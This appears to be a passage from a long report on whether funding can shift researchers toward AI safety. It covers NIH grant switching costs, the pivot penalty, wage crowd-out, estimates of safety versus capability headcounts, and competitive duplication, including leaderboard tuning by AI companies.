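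During the same period, regulators restricted several consumer internet businesses. They halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020 and fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market power. Later that year they investigated the ride-hailing company Didi over data security, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

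Some commentators outside China interpreted the measures as an attempt to push engineers out of shopping apps and games and into fields such as semiconductors. Regulators instead cited fair competition, financial stability, data security and the welfare of children. The timing fits the commentators' interpretation, since China's leaders were calling for technological self-reliance in the same years. However, each measure also makes sense on its stated grounds, and the ban on tutoring companies seems poorly suited to moving engineers into chip design.

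Even if the curbs were an attempt to move engineers, job losses at internet companies would not prove that it worked. A programmer who loses her job at a games company might join a chip designer, but she might also become a civil servant, move abroad or spend a year unemployed. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual engineers and compare them with similar people whose employers escaped the curbs. Regulators also find it hard to distinguish frivolous from strategic work in advance. Alibaba, for example, was one of the main targets and became one of China's leading developers of AI models.

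In Baumol's terms, the curbs changed the rules of the game by lowering the reward for one kind of work. This can redirect people without anyone having to identify them or offer them new jobs. It can also destroy useful services, and the people who lose their jobs decide for themselves where to go.

### The price of a new research topic

In peacetime, scientists can ignore a government's priorities, so the government has to make them a good enough offer. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how good that offer has to be, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Many NIH grants support projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues targeted calls, and for each one it sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as paediatric brain tumours. Some of these topics come from requests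 by Congress, and others fill gaps in the research the agency supports.

Myers needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call. He used an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the text of the scientist's earlier publications:

similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

A topic has a large weight if a document mentions it often and few other documents mention it. Two papers are therefore rated much more similar for both discussing the same rare virus than for both discussing cells.

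Myers then modelled a scientist as entering a competition if she expects the gain to outweigh the burden of entering. The expected gain depends on the money available and the number of competitors, and the burden depends on how far the call is from her earlier work. Some scientists applied for distant topics when the sums were large, and others passed up topics close to their own when the sums were small. Myers could infer from these choices how much money it takes to make up for a given distance.

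Myers found that it takes a great deal of money to move scientists even a small distance in topic. According to the abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a move of one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Together these figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. In an example from his appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project about one standard deviation further away would be to test a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, still in monkeys.

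Myers's later article for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant, though changes of that size are common in the data. Targeted calls mostly attract people whose earlier work was already close to the topic, and that closeness influenced the decision to apply far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

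Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. This contrasts sharply with OSRD, though Myers followed individual scientists after a single grant, while Gross and Sampat followed a whole country after a programme that had built up new centres of industry.

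Targeted research can still be a worthwhile investment despite high switching costs. The working paper found that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. In the published version, Myers concluded that the scientists who apply for targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense.

The $4 million figure is money for running a laboratory in biomedicine, where one piece of equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, so it is not the price of moving an AI researcher. The chips used to train a more capable model can also run safety experiments. For an engineer who already trains large language models, a project on making them honest may be a smaller change of topic than going from dengue to immunodeficiency. But NIH applicants usually keep their jobs when they change topic, while an engineer who leaves a frontier company for a charity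 may give up much of her salary. Myers's estimates do not include that cost.

Myers's results suggest looking first for people whose work is already close to AI safety, and paying for the move itself. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change the focus of her laboratory. Funders almost always expect new findings in return, which makes a year of learning hard to justify in an application.

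### The pivot penalty

A researcher who agrees to move may do worse work on the new problem than she did on the old one. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* describes a study by Ryan Hill and colleagues of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, a loss that Hill and colleagues called the pivot penalty. It appeared in every field and at every career stage, among more and less productive researchers alike, and it has grown over time.

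For scientific papers, they measured distance by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited in recent work. The distance is zero if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and greatest if the two sets have no journals in common. They judged a paper's impact mainly by the citations it received.

People who choose to change field may differ from those who stay, so Hill and colleagues also studied researchers who moved because of outside events. They found a penalty for these researchers too.

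The COVID-19 pandemic, the largest of these events, drew researchers from many fields toward one urgent problem, and many of them moved before any funder asked them to. The importance of the topic helped everyone who worked on it. Papers on COVID-19 received more citations on average than other papers, but those by authors from distant fields did worse than those by authors from nearby ones.

Whether a move is worthwhile depends on both effects. Suppose work on the new problem is worth V times as much as equally good work on the old one, and moving reduces the quality of a researcher's work by a fraction p. Leaving aside who replaces her, the move produces a gain if

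V × (1 − p) > 1

If moving halves the quality of a researcher's work, the new problem has to be more than twice as valuable as the old one to justify the move. If she loses only 20%, it has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable. Someone who believes that AI safety matters ten times as much as improving a chatbot could accept a loss of quality of almost 90%, while someone who thinks the two are about equally valuable should leave researchers where they are.

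Citations are an imperfect measure of p. A newcomer may do good work but receive few citations because nobody in the field knows her name, or because her method takes years to catch on. A penalty on her first papers also matters less if she stays for twenty years, unless AI advances so fast that the problem changes before she has learned it.

The penalty is also an average over researchers who wanted to move and researchers who had little choice. Funders have reason to prefer people from nearby fields, who cost less to attract and whose work loses less value when they move. But AI safety may need ideas from distant fields, such as cryptography or the study of institutions, and a funder who recruits only from nearby fields will not get them. The editors of *Nature* responded to the findings by calling on science to encourage researchers who explore new fields.

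### How research money turns into higher pay

A larger research budget may not buy more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of qualified people changes little in the short run. When the government spends more, employers compete for the same people and pay goes up. If a budget and pay both rise by 10%, the budget buys the same amount of work as before.

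Goolsbee compared federal research spending with the pay of scientific workers in US survey data. Romer cites his results for 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during a US defence build-up. Goolsbee estimated that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. The journalist Virginia Postrel reports in *Rerouting the pork barrel* that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such increase. This makes it less likely that something else was raising pay for all engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what government research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high.

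Suppose a field has a fixed supply of 1,000 researchers. The government and a group of companies each spend $100m a year on salaries, so each employs 500 people at $200,000. If the government adds $10m to its budget, total spending rises to $210m and average pay rises to $210,000. The government can now employ about 524 people. About $5m of the extra money goes to higher pay for the 500 researchers it already had, and about $5m pays the 24 it hired away from the companies.

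| What happens | Average pay | Government researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $200,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Government adds $10m | $210,000 | 524 | 476 |
| Companies also add $10m | $220,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Government adds $10m and 20 newcomers qualify | $205,900 | 534 | 486 |

The total amount of research does not change in the second row, which is why Goolsbee warned that public money directly crowds out private invention. That is a failure for a government that wants more research overall, but a partial success if the programme's purpose is to draw researchers away from the companies and into different research.

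The outcome in the third row is the greater danger for AI safety. If the companies match the increase, both sides spend more and nobody moves. Frontier companies can afford to match a charity's offer to anyone they particularly want to keep. Their hiring also raises the cost of safety research. A charity with a $10m salary budget can employ 40 researchers at $250,000 each, but only 20 if competition pushes their pay to $500,000.

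One defence of research subsidies that Romer considered is that research needs equipment as well as people, and suppliers can make more equipment when demand rises. He gave this argument little weight because equipment accounted for only 5–7% of university research spending. The argument deserves more weight in AI because compute is expensive. A grant that buys compute for existing safety researchers can increase their output without raising anyone's salary, as long as the chip market can supply it.

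Another defence is that public research attracts private money. ITIF, a US think tank that favours more public spending on research, argues in *Five free market myths about increasing federal research funding* (2021) that companies invest more when they can build on publicly funded discoveries. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result, because a public programme may take researchers from companies in its first few years and later produce discoveries that give companies reasons to hire more. In AI safety, that later hiring could be unwelcome if the discoveries also make AI models easier to improve or sell.

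Another weakness of subsidizing companies is that they may spend the money on work they would have done anyway. Romer cites a study by Wallsten, who found that small US firms largely used government research grants in place of other funds. A frontier company that received public money for safety research could do the same.

In the fourth row of the table, 20 new people qualify, and the government gains 34 researchers while the companies lose only 14. Training therefore makes a funding increase more effective, but it takes time. A funder who raises spending suddenly will bid up pay at first, and the new researchers may arrive just as the funding ends.

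Supporters in Congress wanted to double the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The doubling finished in 2003, and the budget then stayed roughly flat in cash terms. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems for biomedical researchers and did little to improve the poor career prospects that put young people off science. When agencies cut the number of awards, researchers submitted more applications to improve their chances, which put further strain on reviewers.

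Freeman and Van Reenen recommended raising budgets smoothly toward a long-term target, with temporary funding to protect laboratories from abrupt changes. They also argued for funding a younger researcher over an equally good older one. A grant pays for results, but the researcher also learns from the work, and a younger researcher has more years left to use what she learns.

### What the successful programmes had in common

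OSRD and Apollo each had a clear goal, a great deal of money, an organisation with the authority to spend it, and an enemy that most of the country feared. None of these conditions was enough by itself, and two successes are too few to tell which were necessary. The conditions are still a useful test because AI safety meets them only in part.

Success in AI safety is harder to verify than a moon landing or a radar set's ability to detect aircraft. Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and a rising score on some of the field's benchmarks may only mean that models have become more capable. Narrower goals are easier to check. For example, a government could ask for a method that detects hidden backdoors in models, then test candidates on models in which its own staff had planted backdoors.

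A large government could in principle afford salaries for several thousand safety researchers, but in practice money is scarcer. OSRD and NASA were among the most important customers for the skills they needed, and the companies they hired had no consumer product that promised greater profits. Safety funders today, by contrast, are bidding against a booming industry, so their position is closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

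Authority over AI research is even more divided. Vannevar Bush could contract a university to work on a military problem, and NASA could decide which rocket to build, but no organisation has comparable control over AI research. A government could gain some control by attaching conditions to public compute or by requiring companies to do a certain amount of safety work before they release a model. The safety work requirement would increase companies' demand for safety researchers, so the companies would have to pay enough to compete with their own offers for AI development roles.

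The comparison with AI safety is weakest when it comes to the common threat. Fear of Germany made physicists want to build radar, and fear of the Soviet Union made Congress willing to pay for Apollo. In AI, by contrast, rivalry between companies and between countries is a reason to build more capable systems sooner. A government that fears falling behind another country may direct its best researchers toward capability research and regard safety work as a delay.

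COVID-19 is a more hopeful precedent, because the virus threatened every country and scientists switched to studying it without waiting for orders. But the virus was already visibly killing people, whereas many AI researchers doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and those who expect one disagree about when. A serious accident might produce wider agreement. It would then help to have people already trained and methods already tested, as it did with COVID-19, when virologists who had studied other coronaviruses could start work at once.

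Some programmes had most of these advantages and still fell short. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, the effort had a large budget, strong public support and a widely feared disease as its target, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The money paid for valuable research but did not produce a cure. Scientists in 1961 already understood the physics needed to reach the moon, whereas nobody in 1971 knew enough about how cancer works to plan a cure. Parts of AI safety, such as protecting a model's files from theft, resemble the moon landing. Making sure that a system more capable than its designers will do what they intend looks more like curing cancer, and a government that set a deadline for it might get a lot of research but no solution.

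## How many people work on AI safety, and how many on making AI more capable?

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety range from a few hundred to several thousand. Nobody keeps a register of them, and some estimates come from counting staff at known organisations while others come from counting conference papers. A government that hired several thousand safety researchers would probably make the field several times larger, though the exact multiple depends on who is already counted as part of it.

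### Counting organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, and another 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, McAleese had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, also in full-time equivalents.

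He searched for organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, and found 70 technical and nearly 50 non-technical ones. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent research. Where an organisation also did other work, he guessed what share of its people worked on safety. He described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

More than half of the technical organisations have five full-time-equivalent staff or fewer. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Anthropic has 40 on his list, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do) has 31, Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15.

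McAleese fitted curves to the years since 2010 and estimated that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. Another year at 21% would bring the technical total to about 730 in September 2026. But he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in his data from 2010, when the company was founded. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, which makes growth look slower than it was. His separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 26% a year for technical work, though some of that increase comes from organisations he had missed the first time.

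Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher than his current estimate. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from a longer list and partly from the change in method.

He acknowledged that he did not count company staff who only sometimes work on safety, and that there may be many of them. Five engineers who each spend one day a week on alignment do as many hours of safety work as one full-time researcher, but they don't appear on a list of safety teams. The list also leaves out academics who study relevant problems in ordinary computer science departments without calling themselves safety researchers, and it includes only one technical group in mainland China. The non-technical total may be too high, because some of the centres it includes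 study AI and society much more broadly.

### Safety staff at the frontier companies

The companies do not publish the number of people they employ on safety. Olson (2026) asked them for figures for a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

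Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson explains in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column, that the search was deliberately generous. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. She also thought it had probably missed some relevant employees.

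OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. It said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company, and xAI did not reply.

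Anthropic's objection is plausible, since an engineer who protects a model's files from theft may not have "safety" in her job title. But if safety is part of everyone's job, outsiders cannot tell how much safety work anyone does. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of full-time equivalents it devotes to safety and how it defines safety work.

Glass.ai found three times as many safety staff at Anthropic as McAleese had counted six months earlier. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but differing definitions of safety work probably explain more. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, while Glass.ai also looked for people who secure AI products or protect users from psychological harm. Replacing his 85 people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373 at the four companies would raise his technical total from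 604 to about 890.

The other 10,600 or so employees include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as capability researchers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that sales and related roles had grown over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Openings reflect hiring plans, so the mix of current staff may differ. There would be about 15 capability workers for each safety worker if half of the four companies' staff worked on capability, and about 10 if a third did.

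### The AI development workforce

Earlier counts of people who build AI outside these companies were too broad to be of much use here. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a narrower count for the United States. To separate people who build AI from those who merely use it or whose jobs it may change, they defined AI development jobs as roles that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems.

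Experts first read 1,023 job advertisements and judged whether each role contributed directly to developing AI systems and whether it required technical AI skills. They counted a job only if it clearly made a direct contribution, or if it possibly made one and clearly required those skills. A project manager who helped build an AI system could therefore qualify, but an analyst who made dashboards and knew a little about machine learning could not.

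Rathinam and Kinoshita then wrote more than 60 rules for labelling advertisements automatically. Some rules matched key phrases, and others used a language model's answer to a question. They applied these rules to 50,000 advertisements and used the results to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They then ran the classifier on 484.6 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026.

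It identified 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs, or 0.3% of the total. In 2025 there were 331,445, about 0.8% of that year's advertisements. Even technical job titles did not reliably indicate AI development work, since 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers qualified but only 52% of those for data scientists did.

To estimate the number of employees from job advertisements, CSET assumed that people already working in an occupation do the same mix of work as its advertisements describe. If 52% of the advertisements for data scientists are for AI development, CSET counts an employer with 100 data scientists as having 52 AI developers. Adding up all occupations gave 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, about 0.3% of the US workforce. CSET's previous method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. As CSET points out, counting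 whole occupations includes many people who do not develop AI and misses AI developers whose occupation isn't on the list.

The new figure is also uncertain. In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63. But AI jobs made up 42% of the test and only a tiny fraction of the full data. In the full data, wrongly accepting one in every 1,000 ordinary advertisements would produce about 480,000 false matches, nearly a third of all the jobs identified. The test is too small to rule that out. Nobody has directly tested whether the assumption about employees holds for AI jobs either. In a fast-growing field, new vacancies may involve more AI work than existing jobs do, which would make 519,000 too high.

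Most of these workers probably do not do capability research as this report defines it. An engineer who builds a fraud detector for a bank is an AI developer, but her work does not make the most advanced models more powerful. The figure may also include safety researchers who train models.

People who publish research papers are a closer match. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang in September 2026, tracks elite researchers through papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, the conference had 9,617 different authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. The number grew about 39% a year, compared with McAleese's 21–26% for technical safety. One of his readers similarly put growth in capability research at 30–40%. However, a conference gains authors when it accepts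 more papers, and many engineers at frontier companies never publish.

### Safety's share of research papers

AI safety looks much bigger when measured by papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 34 of the papers accepted at major AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5%, were about safety. By 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4%. The share about AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

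*Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition of safety and counted more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of all papers at the leading venues it examined. Its largest topic was "information hazards", which usually means leaks of private or dangerous information. The definition also affects the trend. Safety's share rose thirteenfold in five years in the first count, but only from 9% to 12% between 2022 and 2025 in *Brainrot*.

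*Whose Safety?* reports 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020, while McAleese's growth rate implies only 2.6 times as many technical FTEs. Researchers at the organisations on his list would have had to become about 15 times as productive to write all the extra papers. More likely, most of the increase came from people he did not count. Some of them may have been doing similar work already and started calling it safety when the subject became popular.

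In an even broader count, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, found 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a US organisation. These were 21% of the world total, so the total was about 56,000. China contributed 6,772, but its annual output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States.

### Who counts as a safety researcher?

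Much of the disagreement is about whether research on bias, privacy and fairness belongs to AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and compared how many safety and ethics terms each one matched. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, nearly all of the papers would count, and the field would be more than twice as large as the papers with only safety terms suggest.

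People who worry mainly about catastrophe have a reason to prefer the narrow definition, because counting thousands of privacy papers as safety may make the field look well staffed even though few people are studying how to control a highly capable system. But a narrow definition can also hide neglect. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four machine learning conferences that publish most safety research. Safety research had grown rapidly, but research on racial harm had not grown similarly.

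A second dispute is over work that improves both safety and capability, such as training on human preferences. If whether it counts as safety research depends on its purpose, the company doing it has a lot of influence over how outsiders classify it.

The total also depends heavily on how part-time work is counted. *Mind the Gap!* covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 different authors, or 3.2 per paper. At that rate, the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 would have had about 4,100 authors, nearly seven times McAleese's technical total. Many of them probably wrote one safety paper among several on other subjects. If the 4,100 spent an average of a quarter of their time on safety, which is only a guess, they would amount to about 1,000 FTEs.

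A narrow definition of AI safety work, counted in FTEs, seems most useful for decisions about moving people, as long as it includes academics and part-time contributors. By that count, roughly 1,000 technical FTEs in late 2025 is more believable than 600, though the evidence is also consistent with a considerably higher figure.

### How far the ratio moves

In the table's second row, the narrow figure is McAleese's count of 85 safety researchers at three of the companies, since he had no entry for xAI, and the broad figure is Glass.ai's count of 373. In the last two rows, the narrow figure is McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs, and the broad figure adds 500 non-technical FTEs.

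| Comparison | Narrow count of safety | Broad count of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers to other papers at leading conferences, 2025 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 7 |
| Safety staff to all other staff at four frontier companies | 1 to 128 | 1 to 28 |
| Safety FTEs worldwide to US AI development workers | 1 to 860 | 1 to 470 |
| Safety FTEs worldwide to US AI workers, by whole occupations | 1 to 46,000 | 1 to 25,000 |

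The share of people working on AI safety ranges from 1 in 8 to fewer than 1 in 40,000. The bottom row is useless here because most of its 28 million people do not build AI. The third row also exaggerates the imbalance by including people who develop AI for banks and shops, although it omits every AI developer outside the United States, which makes the imbalance look smaller.

The top row probably overstates safety's share of research. Frontier companies publish little about how they make their best models more capable, so the count of papers misses a lot of capability research. Companies are more willing to publish safety research because it reveals fewer commercial secrets.

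The second row best reflects the choice facing an engineer at a frontier company, but it still counts salespeople as capability researchers. Excluding them brings the broad figure to roughly one safety worker for every 10 or 15 capability workers. Capability workers clearly outnumber safety workers, but claims that the ratio is hundreds to one depend on counting people who have little to do with frontier AI.

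### What a headcount leaves out

Even an exact ratio would not show whether the balance was right, because a headcount gives a new fellow the same weight as the best researcher in the field. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of its work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. She also notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's long document of moral guidelines for its model Claude. She meant both as evidence that tech companies assign few people to work that earns them praise, but the protein-folding team also shows how much a small group can achieve.

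In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. The company dissolved the team within a year. A safety team with a tenth of a company's researchers and a hundredth of its compute may be unable to run the experiments it considers most important, and hiring more people would not fix that.

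Researchers also need access to the models they study. An employee of an AI company may be able to examine a new model while it is still in training and argue for changes before release. Someone at a university often has to wait for the finished product and test it from the outside, without knowing what data the company trained it on. So two equally skilled people can contribute very different amounts depending on where they work.

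McAleese thought that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. When a reader compared AI safety with work on climate change, McAleese cited rough figures for other efforts, which he had found with ChatGPT. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the Human Genome Project about 3,000 researchers, while discovering the law of gravitation took one person. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

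Some of McAleese's examples had rivals, but the rivals did not make the task bigger. Soviet competition, for example, did not make the moon harder to reach. If AI safety mainly needs a few general methods that work on every model, a small group might find them regardless of how many people do capability research. But if each new model has new flaws to find and fix, safety work will grow with the number and complexity of models, and the ratio of safety to capability researchers will matter much more.

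## How much of the effort in AI goes into rivalry and marketing?

A researcher at a frontier company may spend one month on a method that every other company will later copy, and the next month matching a feature that a rival just released. Both months count as capability research in a headcount, although the first may be worth far more to society. Economists have separated the effects of these two kinds of work for ordinary US companies, and have measured how much is at stake in one market where one company's gain is nearly all another's loss. Nobody has done the same for AI, where the best evidence comes from public rankings and company accounts.

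### Telling learning from lost customers

Close rivals often use the same technology, which makes technology spillovers hard to tell apart from business stealing. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated them by measuring how close firms were in technology and in products, using records of US firms from 1981 to 2001. For technology, they compared how two firms' patents divided among 426 classes. For products, they compared how the firms' sales divided among about 600 industries. Both measures use the same formula:

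closeness = sum over all classes of (A's share × B's share) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A firm's "length" is the square root of the sum of its squared shares, and dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1. If firm A has half its patents in batteries and half in screens, and firm B has all of its patents in batteries, their closeness is 0.5 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.7.

IBM and Apple were close in both technology and products, at roughly 0.65 on each measure. IBM and Intel were closer in technology, at 0.76, but scored only 0.01 in products, since Intel sold chips and IBM sold computers. IBM could therefore learn from Intel's research without losing many customers to it. Economists can use pairs like this to separate these two effects.

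For each firm, Bloom and colleagues then calculated two totals of all other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in products. If knowledge spreads, a firm should have more patents, higher productivity and a higher stock market value when firms with similar technology do more research. If rivals steal business, its market value should fall when its product competitors do more research, but its own patents and productivity should not change much. The data fitted both predictions. To check that research was causing these effects, they also used changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

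They estimated a social return of about 55% and a private return of about 21%, so an extra $100 of research added about $55 a year to the economy's output and $21 to the firm's own returns. Both figures are gross, meaning they don't subtract the value research loses as it goes out of date. Small firms had lower social returns than large ones because they tended to work in technological niches, where few others could use their discoveries.

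This exercise would be difficult to repeat for frontier AI companies because most of them, unlike IBM and Intel, are close in both technology and products. That closeness would also make both effects large, so the average for US industry is a poor guide to which is larger in AI.

### A race over millionths of a second

High-frequency trading is much closer to zero-sum. Trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares within a tiny fraction of a second. When news moves the price of a stock index, offers to trade the shares in that index are briefly out of date. The fastest trader tries to buy at the old price before the firm that made the offer can cancel it. If she succeeds, her gain is that firm's loss.

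Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained all the electronic messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. A race appears in these data as a burst of messages about the same offer, some of which succeed while others fail.

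Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. Races typically lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. A single race was worth very little, but races were so frequent that they added noticeably to everyone's trading costs. Extrapolating from London, the researchers estimated that races were worth roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

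That figure is the amount firms compete to win, and they could be spending more or less than that on engineers and equipment. The benefit to society is that prices adjust a few millionths of a second sooner, which helps almost nobody. Budish and other economists have proposed changing the rules of the game, in Baumol's sense, by replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that being a millionth of a second faster would no longer pay.

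The study relied on two features of this market that AI development lacks. Winning customers with a better model can make those customers better off. The losers' efforts also leave no public record, since an AI company doesn't have to disclose a model it abandoned because a competitor released a similar one first.

### Building similar models at the same time

Suppose a new model is worth $400m a month to users, compared with the models they already have. One company finishes it in June, and a competitor would have finished an equally good one in July. The first company has given users one extra month, worth $400m. But it may earn billions of dollars from customers who sign up in June and never leave, most of whom would otherwise have gone to the competitor. If development cost $1bn, the project was an excellent investment for the company and a poor one for society. (The numbers are invented,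 and the example ignores the effect of competition on prices.)

The shorter the lead, the more this example resembles the real industry. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. It had earlier estimated that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. These estimates compare groups of companies, so they do not measure how often one frontier company overtakes another. But they suggest that if the leading company had never existed, users would usually have waited months rather than years for something similar.

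Customers notice when one AI company overtakes another. Digiday reports in *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 132% in early 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to its model Opus 4.5. Growth reached about 144% in the second quarter but fell to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown partly on the poor reception of later Claude models and on OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentioned claims that business is seasonal.

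Even in that weaker quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion. A market growing this fast is very different from a contest over a fixed prize. Anthropic may still be taking business from competitors, though, because they might have served the new customers instead.

The shortage of compute reduces such losses. Anthropic told investors that customers want more than it can supply, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If its competitors are equally short of compute, a company that loses a customer can give the freed capacity to someone on its waiting list. Companies then compete for chips and data centres instead, bidding up one another's costs.

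Much of the duplication probably occurs before release. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and other preparatory work rather than the final training of released models. Companies rarely publish failed experiments, so several teams may spend months discovering that the same idea does not work. Repetition has some value because a second team may notice what the first one missed, but it would be more useful if the teams could compare results.

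### Tuning models for public rankings

Public rankings give companies a reason to work on improvements that users may hardly notice. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the same period. Smaller companies and universities generally tested far fewer.

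Because votes are noisy, testing many variants and picking the highest-scoring one can raise a score even if none of them is better than the others. When Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores were 17 points apart. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will be about 20 points above its true level on average.

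LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. It said that its testing policy was public and open to all developers. It also said that it published scores only for released models, so a company could not simply report its best test result. Private tests can also help a company learn what people like. But a company that can try 27 variants still has an advantage over one that can try two.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the effect of training on Arena data. As the share of this data in a model's training mix rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the gain may have been useful, since the questions came from real users, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge did not improve.

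Llama 4 shows how poorly a ranking can reflect the released product. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place LMArena score of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized.

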